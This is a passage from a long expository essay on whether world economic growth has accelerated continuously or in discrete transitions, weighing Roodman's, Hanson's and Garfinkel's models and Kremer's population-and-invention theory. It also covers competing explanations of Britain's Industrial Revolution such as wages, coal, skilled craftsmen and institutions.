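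Each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit to past data easier. Forecasting is a harder test. Using only data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that total output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The flexible version, which Hanson prefers, predicted only a 22-fold increase, but it has since been too high. It implies growth of about 5.5% a year by 2020, halfway between the rates of farming and industry, while total world output grew by only 3.5% in 2025. De Long's allowance for better goods would add about 0.7 percentage points, which still leaves growth below 5.5%.

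Roodman, replying to Garfinkel, raised the more basic objection that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means the industrial economy already existed in miniature two million years ago and has been doubling ever since. The sum doesn't explain how the state of the economy at one time brings about the next mode. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the world economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, but the equation doesn't include this condition.

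### Roodman's random growth

Roodman kept Kremer's idea that a larger economy grows faster but allowed for accidents. In simplified form, the equation is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + d + random shock

Here Y is total output, s is a constant and d stands for steady losses such as wear and forgetting. The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on output. Growth is exponential when B = 0 and superexponential when B is above zero. When B = 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as in Kremer's simple model for population.

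Because growth depends on the economy's size, a shock that shrinks the economy, such as a plague, also slows its growth for generations. Kremer's regression treats each period's shock as a separate error, although the periods it compares differ greatly in length. Roodman instead used a branch of mathematics that economists also use to price stock options, in which shocks arrive continuously and accumulate.

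Using output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Other choices of data gave values from 0.43 to 0.63. Roodman ran the equation forward many times from 10,000 BCE with different random shocks. In one run output took off by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE. The median date at which output reached infinity was 1527. When the runs start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median, not the random shocks in any one future or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

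Raising or lowering the ancient figures by the full margin of error moves the date only to 2043 or 2050, so the date seems to depend mostly on the modern data. Uncertainty about the figures for 5000 BCE is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that one equation covers the whole span than to doubt the date.

The model's own results give these doubts some support. Roodman fitted the model to the data before each date and calculated the percentile of actual output among the simulated outcomes. If the equation were right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the earlier trend would suggest. All four observations since 1990 are at low percentiles. The gap has since widened. On the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output should have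 been growing at about 8% a year by 2025, more than twice the actual rate.

The equation does worse on other series. For world population, the median takeoff date is 2175, because births fell. For output per person, the typical simulated history takes off before 6600 BCE. When Roodman included the figures back to one million BCE, the fitted model implied a 98% chance that humanity would never take off.

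### A single transition

Garfinkel favours a less structured description, in which growth was slow and irregular until a few centuries ago. Then something changed the way the economy worked, and growth became fast within a fairly short time. A barrier may have fallen, or a new feedback loop may have started. Growth before then need not have followed any neat curve. If it was not hyperbolic, Garfinkel thinks it most likely went through irregular surges and setbacks, with a rough ceiling on how fast farming societies could grow.

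Garfinkel used McEvedy and Jones's population figures to estimate an exponent measuring how strongly population growth depended on population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. The exponent was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. On data up to 1700, its plausible values ranged from −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer periods more weight made the exponent significantly positive at most dates, but only because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was beginning.

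Roodman replied that this is mainly evidence against an exponent of 1, and that any positive exponent eventually leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the point. The top of the range, 0.5, is very close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so the premodern figures barely distinguish Roodman's acceleration from no acceleration.

Garfinkel has other reasons for preferring a transition, besides the opinion of most economic historians and their accounts of Britain's take-off. Poor institutions hold some countries back today regardless of their size, as the contrast between North and South Korea shows. A country can grow very quickly once such an obstacle is gone, and perhaps every country once faced such obstacles. Farming societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and much of their growth came from clearing land and spreading crops. A model that treats growth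 from the first farmers to the present as a single process leaves out these differences.

### Simplicity and the years after 1500

Christiano accepted much of Garfinkel's criticism of the data but not the conclusion. If the figures before 1500 are worthless, they can't count against a steady acceleration either, so the choice depends on which description was more plausible before looking at the data. Christiano preferred Roodman's steady acceleration because it has four adjustable numbers, half as many as Hanson's series of jumps, and a description with more numbers should fit better even if it is wrong. The main reason to take the jumps seriously is the traditional story of agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Christiano considered about as speculative as the ancient population figures.

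Only the years after 1500 have reasonably good data, and Christiano argued that three exponentials fit them very badly. The growth rate of total output rose gradually from 0.3% to 3% a year over about five centuries. Christiano also thinks history should be measured in doublings of output rather than years, because an acceleration is likely to come after some number of doublings. By that measure, the five centuries since 1500 provide about as much evidence as the eleven thousand years before them.

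Garfinkel answered that a transition need not look like one exponential taking over from another, especially for the world as a whole, since new methods reach countries at different times. The shape of the curve between 1500 and 1800 is uncertain, and the one-off exchange of crops with the Americas raised population during those years. Garfinkel also thought that historians' accounts and the differences between farming and industrial economies should count for at least as much as simplicity.

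Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump less likely. If energy, education, law, finance and attitudes to commerce all affect growth, they would have had to change together to cause a jump; otherwise growth would have risen gradually. Garfinkel responded that most of them did change within a few centuries, perhaps because each helped bring about the next.

A gradual rise in growth after 1500 is evidence against an abrupt switch, but a transition lasting four centuries would look much like a steady acceleration during that period. The two differ in the growth they imply before the period, where the data are worst, and after it. Roodman's equation does not predict the slowdown of recent decades. A completed transition fits the slowdown better, though Christiano notes that Hanson's modes do not predict it either. On the available figures, a single drawn-out transition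 is at least as plausible as a continuous acceleration, which is all Garfinkel claims.

In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes gave a reason why steady invention might look like a jump. The effect of an improvement on total output depends on the size of the industry it affects. Even an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. Total growth can therefore pick up quickly when the industries that were already improving become large.

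### Newer tests on productivity

Recent work has turned from ancient populations to total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as in standard theory. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year, but by only 1% a year once it has reached 200. The percentage growth rate therefore falls unless the yearly gain increases. Philippon uses the model to suggest that, in the more distant past, the yearly gain stayed roughly constant for long periods and stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

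*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same additive pattern across countries and periods, using a statistical method that initially gave more weight to the usual percentage growth. (Callum Jones is not the Charles Jones of the idea equation.) Professional forecasts of productivity also fit the additive pattern better than percentage growth.

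These results favour jumps over continuous acceleration, and they use better data than anyone has for the ancient world. But they concern productivity, and productivity growth can slow while growth in total output speeds up, if population and capital are growing fast enough. They also do not show whether growth was accelerating between 5000 BCE and 1500, the period on which Kremer's explanation most depends.

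### What each description implies for the future

In Roodman's equation, acceleration is normal and the steady growth of recent decades is a temporary departure. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives an even chance that total output will be growing by 30% a year or more by 2043. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the model's forecast as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. It could expand enormously, most likely because of AI, or collapse. In one of his simulations, production wears down natural resources, and output soars and then drops to zero.

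In Hanson's account, the economy could jump to a faster growth mode at any time, regardless of how growth was changing beforehand. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last, so the next one would double the economy about every two weeks. In one case Hanson works through, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The forecast rests on three ratios between successive modes, one of which compares the growth of early human populations with the evolution of animal brains. The timing is even less certain. If each mode lasts until output has grown by about as much as it did in earlier modes, the next should have arrived by 1996. Another method gives 2067 or 2075.

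We can't extend a curve from a single transition or use it to date the next one. Another acceleration is still quite possible, because growth has sped up sharply at least twice, with farming and with industry. Garfinkel thinks this record alone should put the chance of at least one more such change above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions, but below what the hyperbolic trend would suggest. Christiano reads the historical trends as "maybe, maybe not". The history is enough to reject the assumption that the future must resemble the recent past, but the forecast depends mainly on what is happening in technology.

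Christiano also describes how a smooth process could look like a jump. Suppose an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. While it is tiny, it makes no visible difference to the total. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds ten.

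## Did larger societies invent more than smaller ones?

Kremer also tested the theory without relying on ancient world population totals, by comparing regions that had lost contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between continents. For the next 11,500 years, almost no ideas passed between the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania.

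Suppose each region began with the same technology and population density. A larger region would have had more inventors, so its technology should have advanced faster and eventually supported more people per square kilometre.

### Five separate regions

The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus, and the densities that the simple model produces.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
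|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. According to an article by Jared Diamond that Kremer cites, Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers, fire-making and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so if population had no effect and every order were equally likely, this order would have a 1 in 24 chance of occurring.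 Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

For the last column, Kremer started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the research productivity that brings the Old World to its actual density in 1500. The model then correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania hardly rose in 11,500 years. But it gives the Americas only a sixth of their actual density, and it requires research productivity about six times as high as Kremer's estimate from world population. Kremer could raise the American figure to about 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

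The model does less well on tools. It predicts a population density only 10% higher in Australia than in Tasmania, which corresponds to technology about 3% better if α is two thirds. That gap is much too small to explain why Tasmania lacked boomerangs and handles. To explain that, the model would have to include the loss of techniques as well as their invention. Kremer mentions this addition but doesn't make it.

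### What else differed

The odds of 1 in 24 hold only if nothing else favoured the larger regions. But a continent usually has more kinds of wild plants and animals than an island, so its people may start farming earlier. Ashraf and Galor, following Diamond, argue that early farming freed some people from producing food, so they could develop writing, science and technology. On this account, the Old World could have come first because of its crops and livestock, even if the number of inventors did not matter.

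The regions did not start out equal either. People had lived in Africa for nearly 200,000 years before the seas rose, but may have reached the Americas only a few thousand years before. Australia's population density in 1500 was still below the starting density Kremer assumes for it, so it probably started lower than he assumes.

Density is also a poor measure of technology among people who don't farm. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, cite a study of 167 indigenous societies in which rainfall, frost, slope and the variety of habitats predicted hunter-gatherers' population density. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly mild climate. Kremer's starting density would have given Flinders Island about 21 people, few enough to die out through bad luck alone.

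Britain is a better comparison in one respect, because its climate and wildlife resemble those of nearby Europe. The sea cut it off around 5500 BCE and it fell behind, until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. But Europe's first farmers had got their crops from south-west Asia. So Britain fell behind at least partly because it had lost contact with its neighbours, not only because it had few inventors.

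That leaves one large contrast, between the Old World and everywhere else, with several possible causes. The contrast fits Kremer's theory and is hard to explain if technology advances at the same pace everywhere, but it can't separate the effect of population from the effect of crops and animals.

### Losing skills in Tasmania

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that small populations gradually lose difficult skills. *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) describes his model before criticising it. In the model, every learner copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do as well or better, and the next generation copies the best of them. A large group will probably contain such a learner, but a small one may not, and then the skill declines.

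Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, defend the model and give its equation. In slightly simplified form it is

change in average skill per generation = −c + v × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from one another, c is the average loss in copying, and v measures how much learners differ in their results. Maintaining a skill takes about 620 people if c is seven times v, about 1,700 if c is eight times v, and about 4,600 if c is nine times v. An isolated population of 3,000 would therefore keep skills with the first two ratios and slowly lose those with the third.

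Population size has a much weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. Doubling the population always adds the same amount, 0.69 × v, to the change in skill, whereas in Kremer's model it doubles the number of inventions. So even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, it doesn't follow that a hundred million people invent ten times as much as ten million.

Henrich wrote that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had hundreds more. Collard and colleagues traced this claim to an earlier archaeologist, who had compared the Tasmanian total with a rough guess for several mainland tribes combined. Collard's team instead relied on systematic counts of the tools that five Aboriginal peoples used to get food.

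| People | Tools | Parts in all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |

The Tasmanians are at the low end but not far from the others. The counts weaken Henrich's argument a little less than Collard and colleagues suggest, because the Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt also live on islands. All three island peoples had fewer tools, with fewer parts, than the two mainland peoples. But five cases are too few to prove much, and people may need more equipment in a dry interior.

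The evidence that Tasmanians lost skills is thin. Bone points are the only tools they certainly stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. Fish bones disappear from the island's rubbish heaps, which Henrich took to mean that people had forgotten how to fish. But the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people ate, and with plenty of seals and shellfish, fishing may not have been worth the effort. Henrich and colleagues saved a full reply on Tasmania for a separate paper and argued that their case depends little on this one example.

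### Toolkits in Oceania and elsewhere

The Pacific islands provide more cases, and the sea between them limited how much people could learn from their neighbours. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing gear of ten island groups around the time of early European contact, counting the tools and the working parts in each. According to the columnist Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. The result held after Kline and Boyd allowed for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each group and for the risk of food running out.

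Collard led a similar study of 40 groups of farmers and herders, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts. The risk of food shortage did not explain this relation.

Hunter-gatherers show no such pattern. Collard and colleagues list six studies that found no effect of population, including samples of 20, 49 and 85 groups. In most of these studies, toolkits were more elaborate where food supplies were more likely to fail, presumably because people facing shortages make specialised tools. Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) describes two Inuit groups in Greenland that had complex equipment although each numbered only a few hundred people.

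Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies measured the wrong population, because the theory is about how many people share knowledge. The samples treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate peoples, although they intermarried and met for yearly rituals. The population figures were also doubtful. The source behind most of the studies agreed with the reliable counts for only one of the 15 Californian groups that had them, and it gave 360 people for a group that another scholar put at 3,900. Henrich and colleagues also object that three of the six studies use much the same data and that one contains no statistical test.

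Collard and colleagues reply that the studies of farmers mostly used the same kind of population figures and still found an effect. They add that toolkits are most elaborate in the least productive places, so for population to explain this, the true populations would have to be largest where food is scarcest. That is a good argument about the number of people but a weaker one about contact, because people in places where food is scarce often travel widely and may learn from more neighbours.

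Researchers can control group size in laboratory experiments, although the groups are far smaller than a society. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups developed better techniques for tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaws. In one, small groups were more likely to give up a complex tool for a simple one. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), however, paper planes improved over successive rounds when people could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. Comparing more designs may have overloaded their memory.

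Kremer's argument depends mainly on farming societies, because most of the acceleration came after farming began. The results for farmers and islanders support it modestly. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that larger societies also have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who get better through practice. This objection is a problem for Henrich's account of copying but hardly for Kremer's argument, since Kuznets counted specialisation among the ways a larger population helps people invent.

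A more serious problem is that technology also affects population. An island with better fishing gear can feed more people, so population and tools could rise together even if larger populations didn't invent more. This is a real possibility, because Ashraf and Galor found that places where technology advanced more between 1000 BCE and the year 1 had larger increases in population density over the following thousand years, with little change in income per person. Their study doesn't test whether population speeds up invention, and their model works whether it does or not. Kremer's comparison of regions avoids the problem by starting from land area, which technology didn't affect.

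### The Black Death

The Black Death reduced Europe's population for reasons unrelated to technology, so it can be used to test part of the theory. In Kremer's figures, the population fell 24%, from 79 million in 1300 to 60 million in 1400. In the model, with α at two thirds, a fall of that size raises the survivors' income per person by about 10%, and historians agree that wages did rise. The rise supports the Malthusian half of the theory but isn't evidence about invention, because it requires no new ideas.

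It is harder to test whether the smaller population invented less. If each survivor was as inventive as before, Europe produced 24% fewer inventions. The loss was smaller if higher income gave people more time or better tools for inventing, and there was no loss if each survivor became 32% more inventive. Gutenberg was printing by about 1450, when Europe's population was still about the same as in 1300 or smaller, but one invention doesn't show how fast technology was advancing.

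The effect on technology would also have been too small to detect in medieval records. At Kremer's rate of 0.17% a year per billion people, losing 19 million inventors would have left technology about 0.3% lower after a century. World population fell by only about 3% between 1300 and 1400, and techniques that people already knew mostly survived. So the plague isn't evidence for or against Kremer's theory of invention.

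### Contact, cities and time to invent

Kremer's simple model counts the whole population as researchers. This is reasonable only if the share of people who invent and their chances of learning from one another stay roughly the same, which they did not in the comparisons above. The Old World had more people than Tasmania, but it also had trade routes, cities, writing and a class of people who didn't have to find their own food.

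Contact between populations can increase invention even if the number of people stays the same. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models populations that develop separately and combine their techniques when people move between them. If two groups each know ten techniques and have none in common, each has 45 possible pairs to try, or 90 in total. Once they share all twenty techniques, there are 190 pairs. Writing has a similar effect, because a reader can learn from people who are far away or dead.

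Henrich and colleagues cite studies of modern cities in which population strongly predicts the number of patents and inventors. But inventive people also move to large cities, which may explain part of this relationship. Cities bring people into more contact with each other, so a country could gain from urbanising even if its population stayed the same.

The share of people with the time and education to invent can matter more than the total population. A country of 10 million has 200,000 potential inventors if one person in fifty has that time and education, while a country of 100 million has only 100,000 if the share is one in a thousand. The larger country's size is still an advantage, because it could overtake the smaller one by educating more people, but it may not do so for centuries.

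### China and India

By Kremer's figures, China had 225 million people in 1750 and India had 175 million, together more than half of the world's 720 million. Europe had 140 million. China and India should have produced more than half of the century's inventions if people everywhere were equally inventive, yet neither industrialised first.

Small countries can be rich today because, as Kremer points out about Belgium, they can use ideas from elsewhere. But that does not explain why people in Britain, a much smaller country than either, built the new machines first.

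Kremer's other reply was that poor people may invent less. Suppose two countries have the same land and technology, but custom in one favours larger families and its income per person settles at half the other's. If land's share of income is one third, the poorer country has eight times as many people, so it invents less in total only if each person is less than an eighth as inventive. If the model includes capital and land's share is only a tenth, the poorer country has 128 times as many people, and each would have to be less than 1/128 as inventive.

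Differences in schooling, government and the freedom to profit from an invention are a more likely explanation than low income alone. Kremer accepts that such differences may matter more than population across countries or over short periods, but expects them to average out over very long ones. The Industrial Revolution began in one small country and took only a century or so, so by Kremer's own account population may not be its main cause. A large, connected population could still help explain why it happened in the Old World rather than in Australia, and in the eighteenth century rather than in 3000 BCE.

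## Was population what held back the Industrial Revolution?

An Industrial Revolution may require a large population even if something else was in shorter supply in eighteenth-century Britain. Economic historians have pointed to rewards for inventors, education, expensive labour, useful knowledge, workable property rights and land. Most of these explanations are compatible with population mattering too, so the question is how much each one adds.

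### Population and rewards in one model

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, simulates population and rewards for invention together. The simulation starts in 25,000 BCE with 3.34 million people and advances in 25-year steps. In each step, people divide their time between working and raising children. When wages are very low, a rise lets people cover bare necessities with less work, which leaves time for more children. When wages are high, time spent on children costs more in lost earnings, so families become smaller. Death rates fall as income rises. Research follows the idea equation, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5.

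The remaining factor in the model is the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or patrons. Workers can move freely between research and ordinary production, so both must pay the same wage. The share of output that goes to inventors therefore equals the share of the workforce in research, so an economy that spends 1% of its output on inventors has 1% of its workers in research.

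Jones first ran the model with the share constant at 0.5%. Income per person hardly changed for thousands of years, then rose sharply at about the time of the actual Industrial Revolution. So the loop between people and ideas can produce a take-off without any change in institutions. But in this version, the simulated population was larger than the actual population for most of history.

Jones then chose the share for each period that made the simulated population match Kremer's figures. When the actual population stagnated or fell, even a share of zero gave too much growth, so Jones lowered productivity instead, as a war or a plague would. The table shows each influence on research as a multiple of its level in the first period. Multiplying the three influences together gives the number of new ideas per year.

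| Period | Rewards | Population | Earlier ideas | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Years 1–1000 | 7 | 19 | 2.0 | 267 |
| 1500–1900 | 39 | 38 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 245 | 108 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

Up to 1900, population and rewards contributed about equally to the output of ideas. Between the last two periods, rewards multiplied that output by 6.3, while population multiplied it by 2.8. Because the two effects multiply, the same improvement in institutions would have produced fewer new ideas in the ancient world, where fewer people could respond to it, than in the twentieth century. Jones suggests that ancient Rome and medieval China may have grown richer for a while because their institutions encouraged invention, and that living standards stopped rising or fell when those institutions disappeared.

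When Jones held the share at its nineteenth-century level permanently, the take-off still happened, but more than 300 years later.

Nobody has measured these rewards. Jones inferred them from population, so anything else that raised population, such as new crops from the Americas, appears in his estimates as better rewards. The twentieth-century share of 5% is an assumption. The large increase also comes in 1900, more than a century after the first cotton mills. Simulated income per person is only $603 in 1900 (in 1990 dollars), while the estimates Jones used put it at about $950 in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. The 300-year delay therefore concerns the mass prosperity of the twentieth century and does little to explain why Britain mechanised in the eighteenth.

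Even the take-off without better institutions depends on the parameters. Income per person can keep rising in this model only if λ/β is larger than land's share of output, which Jones set at one third. Jones's values give a λ/β of 1.5, but Eden and Kuruc use a more recent range of 0.2 to 0.5. One third is near the middle of that range, so if land's share was that high, population growth might never have led to an industrial revolution.

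### Education and smaller families

In Jones's simulation, the rise in rewards comes from outside the model. In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil proposed a theory in which population growth eventually changes the economy by itself. Economists call this unified growth theory because one model covers both the Malthusian economy and modern growth.

A larger population advances technology faster, as in Kremer's model. Faster change makes education more valuable, because educated workers adapt more easily to unfamiliar methods. While change is slow, parents gain little from schooling their children, and higher income leads them to have more children. Once change passes a certain speed, parents begin to pay for education. For a time, rising income lets them have more children and educate them better. As education becomes more valuable still, they have fewer children and spend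 more on each. Better-educated workers then speed up technology further, and because population grows more slowly, the gains raise income per person.

*Unified Growth Theory* (Galor, 2024) compares this to a kettle, in which the water looks much the same until it boils. The best evidence is for the final stage. Galor cites studies of Germany, Ireland, England and several other countries in which families traded off the number of children they had against the children's education. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf conjecture in a VoxEU article that early industrialisation moved unskilled farm workers into skilled jobs, which would fit a rising demand for skill.

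The main difficulty with Galor's theory is that schooling came late. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) found that literacy did little to explain which English counties industrialised. The average length of schooling hardly rose during the Industrial Revolution, and births didn't fall until about a century after its first inventions. The theory therefore better explains why growth lasted and raised incomes than why it began. Galor also doesn't say how fast technology must change before parents start paying for education, so the theory can't predict when they will.

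Galor also describes a process that works "irrespective of population size". In this process, families inclined to educate their children had more surviving descendants, so the inclination spread and helped technology advance. Records of nearly half a million descendants of settlers in Quebec show that settlers with moderately large families had more descendants after four generations than those with the largest. But the settlers had plentiful land, unlike most farmers in a Malthusian economy, and the records don't show whether their descendants invented more. If this process was important, the number of people mattered less than Kremer supposed.

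### When English productivity began to grow

Any explanation of why growth began in England has to fit the date when it began. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated that date from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If production methods had improved in the meantime, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more. They began to earn more later in the seventeenth century, which suggests that productivity was growing.

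To measure that growth, Bouscasse and colleagues needed to know how much wages change when only the population changes. They took this from the Black Death, when wages rose by about 0.7% for every 1% fall in population between the 1340s and the 1360s. They treated lasting wage changes that population could not explain as changes in productivity, and later added estimates of capital and of the declining importance of land. In their main results, total factor productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

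The date when productivity growth began is uncertain. The simplest version of the model gives a 73% chance that it began before 1680, although the fuller versions strongly favour 1600. Productivity may also have grown slowly before 1600. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply growth of about 0.4% per decade, though the margin of error includes zero.

However, even a rise from 0.4% to 2% would be fivefold, while world population grew by only 70% between 1300 and 1700, from 360 million to 610 million. In Kremer's simple model, that would have made technology advance only 70% faster. England had about as many people in 1300 as in 1630, but lasting growth came only after 1630. Something other than population must have changed, at least in England. It may have been access to ideas, since printing spread across Europe after 1450 and let English inventors learn from many more people.

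### Expensive labour and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap. Machines that saved labour or burned coal were therefore profitable in Britain when they would have lost money elsewhere. For example, a machine that costs £30 a year to run and replaces one worker would be worth building where workers earn £40 a year but not where they earn £20. In Allen's account, growth during the seventeenth century had raised English wages, which made it worth inventing the spinning jenny and other textile machines. Cheap coal made it worth inventing the steam engine and a way to smelt iron with coke.

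Over short periods, this is almost the opposite of Kremer's argument. A larger workforce would have lowered wages and weakened the reason to mechanise.

Coal use supports Allen's account. By 1700, coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales. The evidence on wages is less favourable. Kelly and colleagues compared England's 41 counties and found that textile mills had grown up where wages were low. The south, where wages were high, lost its established textile industry to the poorer north. Other things being equal, a county where wages were 10% higher in the 1760s had a 44% smaller share of its male workers in textiles by 1831. Being close to coal made no difference, because early mills used little steam power.

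These results show where in England the mills went, but Allen wanted to explain why they appeared in England and not in France. Wages could have been high enough to make machines profitable throughout England, and mill owners could then have chosen the cheapest counties. But Kelly and colleagues also report that French labourers cost employers no less than English ones for the same amount of work. And many new products of the period, such as gas lighting and the smallpox vaccine, are hard to explain as ways to save labour. High wages may have influenced some inventions, but they are a doubtful explanation for the period's inventions as a whole.

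### Useful knowledge and skilled craftsmen

Joel Mokyr, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2025, distinguishes two kinds of useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, as in a recipe, and propositional knowledge is understanding why it works. People who have only the recipe can improve it by trial and error, but they often reach a dead end. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) describes how the precise measurements and repeatable experiments of the Scientific Revolution helped each kind of knowledge improve the other, as happened with the steam engine.

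The best evidence for Mokyr's view is that progress continued, whereas earlier waves of invention had petered out. Mokyr called this the "true miracle" of the Industrial Revolution (quoted in Hanlon 2022, *The Rise of the Engineer*). But some of the period's most famous inventions needed little science. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a tinkerer who made small mechanical improvements, according to Econlib. Scientific ideas also crossed borders easily, so they don't explain why Britain industrialised before France.

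In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) argue that Britain's advantage was its supply of craftsmen who could adapt and improve new machines. A carpenter could build a spinning jenny, but later textile machines needed metal rollers and gears that fitted together precisely. In a 1799 insurance contract, one mill's machinery was listed as "clockmaker's work" and valued at £950, nearly three times as much as the mill's power supply. In France, Jacques de Vaucanson built an advanced lathe around 1750, forty years before similar ones appeared in Britain and the United States, but France had too few people able to use the idea, and nobody there developed it further.

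The county comparison supports this. To estimate how many mechanics and toolmakers each county had before most of the mills were built, Kelly and colleagues counted the men in these trades aged 60 or over in the 1851 census, most of whom had been apprentices in the 1790s. A county with 10% more of these workers had about a 21% larger share of men working in textiles. Mechanical skill, low wages and access to markets together accounted for 70% of the variation between counties.

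Mills could have attracted skilled workers, so Kelly and colleagues also used the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century. They expected the price to be low where metalworking was already common, and it predicted the later supply of mechanics. Estimating the effect of skill from these price differences gave the same result. Apprentices learned from a master, often with little schooling, so the evidence favours the practical side of Mokyr's account over the scientific side. Coal also helped, because cheap heat had supported metalworking for centuries.

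### Parliament after 1688

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament gained lasting power over the Crown. In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that this made property secure, because the king could no longer seize wealth or change the law at will. People who expect to keep their gains have more reason to invest and invent.

In *How the Glorious Revolution crushed the NIMBYs* (Works in Progress, 2026), Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood argue almost the opposite, that property rights had been too strong and too tangled. Many people had a claim on the same land, inheritance rules made it hard to invest in improvements, and nobody took responsibility for roads. After 1688 Parliament could rearrange these rights, and landowners accepted the changes because they now controlled Parliament. Similar reforms failed in Spain, where nobles, the church and town oligarchies blocked a single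 income tax in 1746, and in France, where the Parlement of Paris refused to register a reform of property and taxes in 1776.

The failed reforms make it plausible that institutions held back other countries. But English productivity probably began to grow before 1688. In the simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, it rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680. There was no obvious jump in growth after that, with rates of 4.2% per decade in the forty years before 1680 and 4.5% per decade from then until 1810. These rates are higher than in the main results because the simplest version leaves out capital. Parliament's reforms are therefore unlikely to have started the growth, though they may have helped it continue.

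### Overseas trade and land

Overseas trade better explains why growth started around 1600. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2005 that Atlantic trade enriched English merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War of the 1640s and the revolution of 1688. On this view, economic growth caused the political changes, so it would have begun before them. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade.

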